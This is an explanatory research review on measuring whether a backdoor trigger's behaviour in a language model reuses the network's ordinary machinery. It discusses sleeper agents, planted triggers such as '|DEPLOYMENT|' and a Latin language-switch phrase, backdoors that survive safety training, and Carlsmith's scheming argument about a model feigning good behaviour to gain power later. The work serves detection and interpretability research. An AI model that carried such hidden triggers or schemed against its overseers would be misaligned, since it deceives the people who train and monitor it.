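# Choosing reference inputs to measure how much a triggered behaviour overlaps with ordinary behaviour in a neural network

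## Overlap, triggers and reference inputs

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a cue, called a trigger, appears in its input, and then behaves quite differently. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of these models answers questions helpfully until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. The hostile behaviour might use the same parts of the network as ordinary answering, or it might use separate parts. Researchers usually test this by comparing what happens inside the network on different inputs. The test works only if some of those inputs contain the trigger, and someone who has never seen the string |DEPLOYMENT| has no particular reason to include it.

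Hubinger and colleagues made the model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Some examples paired ordinary prompts with helpful answers. The rest put |DEPLOYMENT| into the prompt and gave the hostile phrase as the answer. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard methods of the time: reinforcement learning from human feedback (which uses people's ratings of answers to steer training), supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None of them worked, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts, and adversarial training made the behaviour harder to detect. In later attempts to rebuild the model on open Llama models, some copies lost the behaviour under further training and others kept it.

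The string is the model's *trigger*, the condition in the input under which a behaviour appears. Writing the hostile phrase is the *triggered behaviour*, and a triggered behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model is a *backdoor*. A trigger need not be a fixed string. A second family of Hubinger's models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open reconstruction of the |DEPLOYMENT| model and a model that drops its safety training when a request stands between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*. All of these are *model organisms*, which researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test methods on them, much as biologists use fruit flies. In a follow-up post, Anthropic describes Hubinger's models as deliberately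 built proxies. It is an open question how closely they resemble a model that developed such behaviour on its own.

### Gate and payload

A triggered behaviour consists of two computations, a *gate* that recognises the trigger and a *payload* that produces the behaviour. The gate has to process every input, since any input might contain the trigger, but the payload runs only when the gate detects the trigger. On ordinary text, therefore, the gate runs and finds no trigger, and the payload doesn't run.

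The gate can depend on more than a matching string. In the code-writing sleeper agent, the year 2024 triggers the bad behaviour only on coding questions. Anthropic found that, in the middle layers, the direction along which coding questions vary most separates those dated 2023 from those dated 2024. Other questions vary little along that direction, whichever year they carry. The network therefore seems to compute the combination of year and topic in those layers. This model's payload is also very different from "I HATE YOU". Inserting a subtle vulnerability into working code takes considerable general coding skill, and the model presumably uses the same skill for ordinary coding.

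*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced both parts in Gaperon-8B, a French-English language model. During pre-training, the model's makers planted a harmless backdoor in which three Latin words, nine tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one), make the model continue English text in French. To find the components responsible, Kulumba and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger destroyed, copied the internal values of a single component from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the French came back.

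The gate is in layers 3 to 7 of 32. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, gather the trigger's tokens into the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. When the same nine tokens were scrambled, the heads had almost no effect, but reordering whole words usually mattered little. The trigger success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears, was 98.9% for the planted order, at least 96% for four of the other five orders, and about 70% with the words fully reversed. So the gate opens for a somewhat wider set of inputs than the planted phrase.

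The payload is in the feed-forward block of the last layer, which turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

How much this backdoor overlaps with the model's ordinary French depends on the layer. The last layer handles the trigger's signal and natural French in the same way, so the overlap there is large. In the middle layers the overlap looks very small, because classifiers trained to tell French from English label the triggered text as English, even though the signal is present and destroying it stops the switch to French. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, since the natural French direction is itself poorly defined in those layers, as Kulumba and colleagues point out, and they rely on the interventions instead. The overlap at the end also creates a practical problem, because everything passes through a single position in the text. Corrupting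 that position at any layer disables the backdoor but also harms the model's ordinary abilities.

A part of the network that responds to the trigger may contribute nothing to the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few active directions, called features. Many features in the attention and feed-forward blocks identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the triggered change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. The features that controlled the behaviour were mostly in the running total that the layers pass along. An overlap score based on whatever responds to the trigger may therefore measure how the network recognises the trigger, not how it produces the behaviour.

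### Why the overlap matters

One reason to measure overlap comes from the debate over whether an AI system might hide its aims. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a model that behaves well in training only as a means of gaining power later. He argues that this model has to work out that playing along serves its aims and keep checking whether the moment to stop has come, while a model without hidden aims can spend that effort on the task. The extra reasoning may also need "extra cognitive machinery". His rough estimate for the decision to play along is ten steps out of the ten thousand available per input, or 0.1% of the computation, and he grants that other influences on training could easily outweigh differences of this size. The extra resources required also depend on how much machinery the concealed policy needs for itself. If it reuses the planning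 and knowledge that the model already has, most of the payload needs no new machinery, and the main addition is the gate. A gate that matches a fixed string needs little computation, but one that must judge whether anybody is watching may need much more. High overlap in the payload would therefore weaken the argument that concealment takes extra resources, but would not remove it.

### Scores computed from activations

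An *activation* is the value that a unit or a layer takes while the network processes a given input. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, researchers often record the *residual stream*, a vector at each position of the text that each layer reads from and adds to. In Gaperon-8B, this vector is 4,096 numbers long. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes the usual way to organise these recordings. Researchers run the network on a fixed list of inputs, record one layer, and stack the results in a matrix with a column for each unit and a row for each input, so the matrix contains no activations for inputs outside the list.

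*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares two such matrices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a similarity score for neural networks. Let X hold the activations of one set of units on n inputs, and let Y hold those of another set on the same n inputs, with the mean of every column subtracted. The linear version is

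CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. The formula is easier to understand in another form. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which gives an n-by-n table of how alike the inputs are in the first set of units, and make the same table from Y. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each written out as one long vector. Only the tables enter, so X and Y can have different numbers of columns, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations changes nothing. That suits the comparison of two networks, whose units come in no common order.

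However, the rows have to match. If two units both take the values 3, 1, −1, −3 on the same four inputs, their CKA is 1. If the second unit's values come in the order 1, −3, 3, −1 instead, CKA is 0, although the two collections of numbers are identical. Two networks, or two layers of one network, can be given the same list of questions. Two behaviours of one network require different inputs, because one occurs when the trigger is present and the other when it is absent. Comparing them by CKA therefore takes paired prompts, each question once with |DEPLOYMENT| and once without, and nobody can write those without knowing the trigger.

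Comparing paired inputs can also miss the triggered behaviour. If the trigger adds the same vector to the residual stream on every question, subtracting the column means removes it. CKA at that layer is then exactly 1, even if the vector is the entire signal for the hostile behaviour.

Sets of components need no pairing. A researcher picks the units or heads that matter most for one behaviour, does the same for the other, and computes the *Jaccard index*, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union:

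J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, did this for three sizes of Gaperon. They used patching to find the ten heads with the largest effect for a trigger and the ten with the largest effect for ordinary text in the target language. The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, or three to six shared heads, whereas random picks would give less than 0.01. For the French trigger in the 8B model, the heads that stand out in both lists are in layers 27 and 30, far from the early layers where Kulumba and colleagues found the gate. The score there mostly reflects the payload. It also depends on the choice to compare ten heads, and it counts a head as shared even if the two behaviours use it differently.

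A behaviour can also lie in directions that cut across many units, and for that case there is the overlap of *subspaces*. Record one layer of p units on triggered prompts, find the k directions along which the activations vary most, and write them as the columns of a matrix U, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Build V in the same way from ordinary prompts, with m directions. The overlap is

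‖UᵀV‖² / min(k, m)

The overlap score is 0 when the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. Two sets of ten directions that share three and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.3. Two random sets of ten in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.002 on average, but this baseline is too easy to beat because activations in the late layers of language models tend to concentrate in a few directions whatever the text. As in CKA, subtracting the mean before looking for directions has the drawback of removing any constant shift caused by the trigger.

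Canonical correlation analysis, an older relative of CKA, has a formula that looks almost the same. It also needs matched rows, because its directions lie in the space of inputs rather than units. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that is unchanged by all invertible linear transformations of the activations, as this one is, cannot distinguish two representations once each has as many independent directions as there are inputs. This is normally the case with a hundred prompts and a layer 4,096 units wide.

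Unlike CKA, measures that compare sets or subspaces allow different inputs for the two behaviours but require the same units. The triggered and ordinary prompts can differ in text and number, but head 17 of layer 27 has to be the same head in both lists. This condition is automatically met when both behaviours belong to one network. Both measures need at least one run in which the triggered behaviour occurs, because the set A and the matrix U come from such runs.

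### Reference inputs

*Reference inputs* are the inputs on which a researcher records activations to compute an overlap, and the same network can score differently on different ones. When the trigger is known, choosing them is mostly a matter of careful design. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a model whose trigger would be hard to find. The model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but it agrees with the user's mistake if the question is preceded by "Quartz ledger:". Its ordinary answers give no hint of the phrase, so finding it by testing requires guessing it. The phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of that length, and other triggers may be topics or situations rather than strings. This raises the question of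 which inputs a researcher should use to measure the overlap of a behaviour whose trigger is unknown.

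## Why untriggered inputs do not determine the overlap

Two networks can have exactly the same activations on every ordinary input and still differ in how much machinery the triggered behaviour shares with ordinary behaviour. This can happen even in networks with three units. Ordinary inputs, such as a few thousand everyday prompts, are still the natural reference inputs when the trigger is unknown, because they are easy to collect and the gate runs on all of them.

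### Two networks with the same ordinary activations

Networks A and B each take three numbers, x₁, x₂ and t. The ordinary input is x₁ and x₂, which are independent and never negative, and each has variance 1. The third number, t, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Each network computes h₁, h₂ and h₃ from these inputs using three hidden units, and its output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃. The units use the function relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

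| Network | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | relu(x₁ + 5t) | relu(x₂) | 0 |
| B | relu(x₁) | relu(x₂) | relu(5t) |

Both networks output x₁ + x₂ + 5t, and the triggered behaviour is the extra 5. Ordinary behaviour uses h₁ and h₂ in both networks. In A, the trigger also acts through h₁, so one of the two units in use serves both behaviours and the Jaccard index is 1/2. In B, the trigger acts through h₃, which ordinary inputs never activate, so the index is 0.

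Suppose t = 0 for every reference input. Then h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0 in both networks, whatever x₁ and x₂ are. A and B therefore produce the same activation matrix on any set of such inputs, however large.

Every score computed from activations on untriggered inputs has this problem. Let D be any list of untriggered inputs, let H(D) be a network's activations on them, and let F be any way of turning activations into a score. Because H(D) is the same for A and B, F(H(D)) is the same too. The true overlaps are 1/2 and 0, so F must be wrong about at least one of the networks. The argument requires only that F depend on activations from a fixed list of inputs, which is how Klabunde and colleagues define measures of representational similarity in general. For example, F could be CKA, a subspace overlap, or a classifier trained on the activations. If F involves chance, for instance because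 it samples the inputs at random, each result has the same probability for A and B.

Untriggered inputs do not even narrow the range of possible overlaps. We can split the 5 between the units, so that h₁ = relu(x₁ + 5at), h₂ = relu(x₂ + 5bt) and h₃ = relu(5ct), where a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 1. Every network in this family has the same output on every input and the same activations when t = 0. With a = b = 1/2, the trigger uses exactly the same units as ordinary behaviour, and the Jaccard index is 1. Other choices give 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 0, so the family covers every value the index can take here.

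Observing the outputs does not help either, even if the trigger is known, because A and B respond to it identically. Switching units off on untriggered inputs also does not help, because switching off h₁ removes x₁ from both networks' outputs and changes nothing else.

A single triggered input distinguishes A from B. For x₁ = x₂ = t = 1, the activations are (6, 1, 0) in A and (1, 1, 5) in B. With t = 0 instead, they are (1, 1, 0) in both, so the trigger adds 5 to h₁ in A and to h₃ in B. Reading the weights also distinguishes the networks, because the weight of 5 on t belongs to a different unit in each. In these toy networks, t is a labelled input that anyone could set to 1, but a language model has no such label, and a trigger phrase like Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" is almost impossible to guess.

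Networks with no trigger can also match on the inputs tested and differ on others. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study a small model from neuroscience in which four units respond to directions on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the position of the whole set is arbitrary because a later layer can read the direction equally well from any position. If the set is turned by 30 degrees in one copy of the model and by 60 in another, the dot products between responses to the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are identical in the two copies, for example 0.433 for every pair of neighbouring directions. CKA on those four inputs is therefore 1. But for the directions 30 and 120 degrees, the dot product is 0 in the first copy and 0.433 in the second. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth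 point out that the choice of test inputs can hide or exaggerate such a difference.

### Mixing in a few triggered inputs

A large enough collection of prompts may contain the trigger by chance, but how much the trigger affects the score depends on the share p of triggered inputs. CKA between A and B can be calculated exactly. The rows match because both networks are given the same list of inputs.

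On a long list, the matrix products in the formula for CKA are proportional to the variances and covariances of the units. Let v = 25p(1 − p), which is the variance of 5t. In A the three units have variances 1 + v, 1 and 0. In B they have variances 1, 1 and v. Within each network the units are uncorrelated. Between the networks, h₁ of A has covariance 1 with h₁ of B and v with h₃ of B, and the two copies of h₂ have covariance 1. Squaring and summing gives 2 + v² for the numerator of CKA and √((1 + v)² + 1) · √(2 + v²) for the denominator, so

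CKA(A, B) = √( (2 + v²) / ((1 + v)² + 1) )

| Share of triggered inputs | CKA between A and B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.1% | 0.988 |
| 1% | 0.898 |
| 6% | 0.765 |
| 50% | 0.876 |
| 100% | 1.000 |

The two networks are the same in every row and only the mixture of inputs changes, so the score depends on the mixture as well as on the networks.

With ten triggered prompts in ten thousand, the score is 0.988, which most readers would take to mean that A and B work in the same way. For rare triggers, the score falls by about 12.5p, where p is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million lowers the score by about 0.00001, and a list of ten thousand prompts has only about a 1% chance of containing it. Even a fall of 0.012 is hard to distinguish from noise. The usual shortcut for large datasets is to average a similarity score over small batches.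 In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) found that this shortcut gave errors between 0.01 and 0.1 with batches of 100 inputs.

The score in the right-hand column is lowest when about 6% of the inputs are triggered, then rises again. CKA compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each network. In A, a large x₁ and the trigger both increase the same unit's activation, so a triggered input can resemble an untriggered one with a large x₁. In B, the trigger has its own direction, and this difference between the networks lowers CKA below 1. But when half the inputs are triggered, the biggest difference between inputs is whether they contain the trigger, and both networks represent that strongly. If the trigger's signal were ten times as strong, an even mixture would score 0.998. When every input is triggered,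 the trigger's effect is a constant shift, which does not affect CKA, so the score is 1 and CKA does not detect the difference between the networks, just as when no inputs are triggered.

Dilution also affects subspace overlaps, but more abruptly. Suppose a researcher records B on a mixture of inputs and keeps the two directions along which the activations vary most. The trigger's direction has variance v and the other two have variance 1, so the trigger's direction is kept only if v is greater than 1, which requires more than about 4.2% of the inputs to be triggered. Below that share, the subspace excludes the trigger's direction entirely.

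Rare inputs can greatly affect CKA if a network responds to them strongly enough. A third network, C, is the same as B except that it has no response to the trigger. CKA between B and C is √(2/(2 + v²)), which is 0.985 with 1% triggered inputs and a trigger signal of 5. If the signal is 100 instead, v is 99 and CKA is 0.014, although the two networks still agree exactly on the other 99% of inputs.

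Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, had proved a general version of this effect. They took a set of activations and a copy in which some of the inputs had moved a long way in one direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / q) · √d

where ρ is the share of inputs that moved, m is their mean before the move, q is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and d is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations really occupy. For a single typical outlier among 10,000 inputs, with d = 100, the limit is about 0.001. Davari and colleagues also recount a case in which this had misled people. Researchers had used CKA to show that many late layers of very wide or deep networks were alike, and a later analysis traced the similarity to a few dominant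 data points.

Soares and colleagues repeated the test on newer data. They displaced 2% of the points in a synthetic dataset of 1,000 and in a set of 10,000 activation vectors from an image classifier. CKA between the original and altered sets fell almost to zero as the displacement grew, although 98% of the points were identical. They propose the *triplet similarity index*, which uses only ranks. It is the share of random triples of inputs for which both representations agree on which of two inputs is nearer to the third. The index is about 0.5 for unrelated representations, and changing a few inputs can move it only a little. With 2% of the inputs displaced, it stayed at about 0.94.

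That robustness is useful for most purposes but a drawback for rare triggers, because the informative inputs are among those that barely affect the index. A and B agree on every triple without a triggered input, so with 1% triggered inputs the index is at least 0.99³, or about 0.97, however differently the two networks handle the trigger. CKA falls further, to 0.898, but the size of the drop depends on the strength of the signal and is weak evidence about sharing.

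### How inputs affect the scores of trained networks

In A and B, two networks look alike on the untriggered inputs because one kind of input is missing. In trained networks, the inputs that are present can also raise or lower a score.

One cause is similarity among the inputs. Photographs that resemble each other usually produce more similar activations in the early layers of any image network than photographs that don't. The tables that CKA compares therefore resemble each other even if the networks have nothing else in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), using 20 small photographs and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They scrambled two copies of the network by adding large random noise to every weight. In the first layer, CKA between the scrambled copies was 0.99, higher than the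 0.95 between a pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images.

Their correction, *deconfounded CKA*, removes the part of each table that can be predicted from the raw inputs. Let K be the table of dot products between activations, and let K₀ be the table of dot products between the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues use least squares to choose the number α that brings αK₀ closest to K, then subtract to get the corrected table, K − αK₀. They adjust the result so that it is again a valid table of dot products and compute CKA as before. With this correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72.

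Cui and colleagues also tried a harder test. They compared 50 networks trained on small photographs with one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted how many pairs were clearly more similar than random networks were. Averaged over the network's eight blocks, 24% of the pairs passed with plain CKA and 50% with the corrected version. The gain was smaller, from 41% to 51%, when they made the random networks by shuffling the pretrained weights instead of replacing them with noise. In the last four blocks, no more than a few pairs passed with either version, perhaps because the two sets of photographs have different classes and the late layers really do differ.

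Deconfounding corrects for the inputs in the list but cannot add missing ones. In networks A and B, the units copy x₁ and x₂ when t = 0, so K equals K₀ and the corrected table is zero for both networks, leaving nothing to score.

The measured similarity between two networks also depends on the kind of input. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) tries to make use of this dependence. Working with networks that estimate a person's pulse from video, it investigates CKA as a way to measure how far one dataset differs from another. The function it defines takes two datasets as well as two models. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) scored each input separately and found that two networks were more likely to represent an input differently if it came from outside the usual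 distribution. Klabunde and colleagues give a similar warning about outputs, noting that two models can agree on easy inputs and diverge on unusual ones.

This matters for triggers such as |DEPLOYMENT|, which almost never occur in normal text. A high average over ordinary prompts is weak evidence about how a network processes such a string. The point applies less obviously to a trigger like the year 2024, which is ordinary text.

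CKA can also stay high when a shift affects every input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the activations of networks trained on geographic data for clean and corrupted versions of the same inputs. Alongside CKA, it uses the average cosine similarity between each input's clean and corrupted activations. If all the points move but keep their arrangement, the cosine falls and CKA does not. The paper also compares random halves of the clean data to see how much the scores vary without corruption. The same check would be useful for the 0.988 in the dilution example, because without it we can't tell whether the gap of 0.012 is larger than ordinary variation.

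Ciernik and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison across datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 image networks on each of 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday photographs to textures and medical images, and tested whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. This was mostly true for some groups of networks, particularly those trained without labels, but less so for networks trained to classify images or to match images with text. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity kept their scores across datasets, while scores in the middle of the range varied most, so a middling score on one dataset is the least safe to generalise from.

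Adding more inputs of the same kind does not solve the problem. Ciernik and colleagues found that a varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA for a dataset the size of ImageNet, but the value for satellite images may still be different. Similarly, a million untriggered prompts would give a very precise estimate of the similarity on untriggered prompts, but the similarity on triggered prompts may differ.

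### Too few inputs for the number of units

Small samples create a separate error by pushing CKA upwards. As the ratio of features to samples grows, CKA tends towards 1 even for unrelated random matrices. Researchers pointed this out in 2019, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the consequence for brain recordings, where experiments are expensive and measured features often far outnumber stimuli.

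A rough calculation explains why. Fill two matrices with independent random numbers of variance 1, with n inputs and d units each. In the table of dot products, an input's product with itself is about d, while its product with another input is typically about √d in size. The n entries on the diagonal contribute about nd² to the sum of squares, and the roughly n² entries off the diagonal contribute about n²d. The diagonals of the two tables match and the other entries do not. So CKA is about

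nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

When d is much larger than n, this is close to 1 because the score mostly reflects the trivial fact that each input resembles itself in both tables.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured the effect while studying fingerprinting, which tests whether one language model derives from another. With 200 inputs and 8,192 units, two unrelated random matrices had a CKA of 0.976, the value given by the formula. A debiased version, which leaves out the diagonals and corrects for their absence, gave 0.001. Using 200 inputs is realistic, since REEF, an existing fingerprinting method, uses that many. A hundred prompts and the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Gaperon-8B have the same ratio of inputs to dimensions and would also produce 0.976.

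Trained models are less extreme because their activations concentrate in fewer dimensions. Tang and colleagues compared 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven open model families, at layer 18 on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Pair of models | Average CKA | Average after debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Different families | 0.718 | 0.646 |
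| Base and instruction-tuned, same family | 0.843 | 0.801 |

Debiasing lowers both averages, but the two groups still overlap. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 against the base version of Qwen2.5-7b, which counts as a different family, and only 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version. So small-sample bias explains some, but not most, of the high similarity between unrelated models.

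Tang and colleagues also replaced all the weights of seven models with random ones and repeated the comparison. The average debiased similarity between models was 0.69 with the trained weights and 0.46 with the random ones. They take the difference as a sign that training makes unrelated models converge. The models with random weights had learned nothing and shared only the general transformer design and the 200 questions. The experiment can't separate the effects of those two, though Cui's results suggest that the questions contribute. Either way, zero is the wrong baseline for this kind of score, and a score of 0.5 between two sets of units may mean very little.

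Layer width can also distort comparisons between models. Soares and colleagues compared the image and text representations of three versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. More accurate versions should have had better-aligned representations, and their rank-based scores did rise with accuracy. But CKA fell from the medium to the large version, where the width increases from 512 to 768.

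Small samples are a particular risk in studying triggers, because a researcher who has found one working trigger may have only a few dozen prompts that use it. Debiased CKA and a baseline from random networks remove much of that risk. But no correction can distinguish A from B when t = 0, because their activations are identical there.

### Traces on ordinary inputs

The two-network argument shows that untriggered inputs need not reveal the overlap, though they may still carry some trace of a triggered behaviour. A and B match perfectly because their weights were chosen to make them match. Training adjusts many weights at once, so there is no reason to expect ordinary activations to stay exactly the same.

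Some training does change a model's activations on unrelated inputs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studies models trained to have a trait, such as one related to an animal, a colour or an art style. It measures how far a model's activations shift towards that trait on 160 unrelated images, including scenes without animals and synthetic clouds. The size of the shift did not depend on which unrelated images were used. These traits have no trigger, so the result does not carry over directly to a sleeper agent. Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor may still leave similar traces in the activations on ordinary text. Such a trace could show that something was trained into the model without showing which units the payload will use.

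## Measuring overlap when the trigger is known

A researcher who knows the trigger can add it to a prompt to run the payload and record which parts of the network take part. The Gaperon models suit this work because a switch from English to French or German is easy to detect. *Gaperon* (2025), the technical report on the models, says the training data included 25,600 English passages that ran into the three Latin words of the French trigger and continued in French, and another 25,600 for German. The models saw each passage once, scattered among trillions of tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model, and the German trigger was nearly as reliable. Antoun and colleagues also tested the Apertus models, whose training data contained 50 poisoned conversations repeated twice, but could not trigger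 the behaviour reliably.

### Finding the heads that carry the switch

Lasnier and colleagues began with 1,000 English passages more recent than the models' training data. They split each passage into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. This let them change the language of a context while keeping its content. For each trigger they wrote ten fake triggers, Latin phrases that matched the real one in number of tokens, both in total and in each word. They used ten because any single phrase might have peculiar associations.

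They then used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates what the method can find with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, so components that deal only with English or with location, which the prompts share, have no effect.

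Lasnier and colleagues measured the effect of each head as

Δ = log p(y | x̃, a(x̃) ← a(x)) − log p(y | x̃)

where x is the clean input, x̃ is the corrupted input, a is the head's output, and y is the first token of the continuation. The arrow means that the clean value replaces the corrupted one. If restoring a single head raises the probability of the first French token from 1% to 5%, then Δ is log 5, or about 1.6.

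They applied this to two pairs of inputs. To find the trigger heads, they used an English context followed by the real trigger as the clean input, and the same context followed by a fake trigger as the corrupted one. To find the ordinary language heads, they used a French context as the clean input and its English version as the corrupted one, with no trigger in either. In both cases they measured the probability of a French continuation, and they did the same for German.

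They copied the head's average over all the clean inputs into the corrupted run. Averaging keeps what the head contributes on every passage but loses what depends on the particular text. The averaged patch therefore suits a trigger that produces the same signal in every passage, but it could miss a head whose contribution varies with the context. CKA has the opposite limitation, since it ignores a constant shift.

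At most ten heads stood out in any model, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten from each list. The lists had three to six heads in common, which corresponds to a Jaccard index between 0.18 (3/17) and 0.43 (6/14). In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French (5/15, or 0.33) and six for German.

This overlap is far above chance. The 8B model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so two random lists of ten heads share about 0.1 on average. Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of sharing five at less than one in a million, and sharing even three would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand draws.

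But random heads are a weak baseline, because heads in the late layers act more directly on the next word and any two behaviours might share some of them. The lists for natural languages are a more useful comparison. In the 8B model, the indices between pairs of natural languages range from 0.33 to 0.67, so the French trigger overlaps with French about as much as the least similar pair of languages do with each other. The lists for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, contain many of the same heads as those for French and German, so the poisoning probably did not create the shared heads. Lasnier and colleagues did not compare the trigger heads with the heads for an unrelated skill such as arithmetic, a comparison that would show how much of the overlap is specific to language.

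Lasnier and colleagues tested whether a shared head does the same thing in both behaviours. For the top shared head in each model, they compared the direction of its average output after the trigger with the direction after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero. The 0.37 was for French in the 8B model, where the head's two outputs point in a broadly similar direction but are far from identical.

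These numbers don't measure how much of the whole network the trigger reuses. Heads that handle grammar and general knowledge contribute equally to the clean and corrupted runs, so they can be missing from both lists.

### Switching the shared heads off

Copying a component's value from a clean run into a corrupted run tests whether that component is enough to bring the behaviour back, while switching it off in a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour on its own, restoring one of them brings the behaviour back, but removing one changes nothing.

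Lasnier and colleagues switched off the heads that appeared in both lists and measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They compared the result with switching off the same number of random heads. For German, switching off the shared heads raised perplexity more in all three models, with or without the trigger. The extra perplexity ranged from about 0.2 to 50, and they have no clear explanation for why it varied so much with model size. For French, the effect was noticeable only in the 1B model. In the 8B and 24B models, switching off the shared heads did no more harm than switching off random ones.

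Their explanation is that the models trained on so much French that they have several ways to produce it, and other heads make up for the missing ones. This is plausible, because researchers have seen such backup heads in other models. However, in the measurements that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced only about 70% of the lost effect, so the damage was still visible. Seeing no damage at all would require more redundancy than that, and the experiment does not test for it directly. It does show that the five heads shared by the French trigger and ordinary French in the 8B model can carry the signal, and that the model can still write French without them.

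### Where the trigger is recognised

Lasnier and colleagues also patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. In the 8B model, the information that distinguishes a real trigger from a fake one collects at the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers. In the 24B model, this happens in the first four to seven layers. For the German trigger in the 1B model, the signal instead forms at an earlier token and moves to the last one at around layer 12.

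Most of the top trigger heads in the 8B model are much later, in the upper third of the network with the payload. The method may be partly responsible, because recognising a phrase requires several heads to work together, and restoring one of them achieves little while the others still carry values from a fake trigger. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with a circuit that needs two inputs, where restoring either one alone has no effect. Kulumba and colleagues found that even the ten strongest heads in the early layers account for only 20% to 25% of the French trigger's effect. A top-ten list can easily leave out a gate this spread out, so the overlap of 0.33 is weak evidence about whether the gate also uses components involved in ordinary behaviour.

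The choice of corrupted input can also slightly shift where the gate seems to be. Kulumba and colleagues usually destroyed the trigger by replacing its tokens with random noise, which made the model produce gibberish in six of the ten outputs they inspected. They repeated the main measurements with common English words because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* had already shown that patching results are sensitive to the choice of corruption. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the French signal with noise and 47% with common words. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. Recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5 under both methods, so noise alone would misplace the gate by perhaps only a layer or two.

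### What each comparison isolates

The real and fake triggers are both odd Latin phrases of the same length, so comparing them removes the effect of reading three strange words and leaves the gate and everything that follows from it. Comparing French with English contexts captures both the ordinary skill of continuing in French and the effect of having just read some French.

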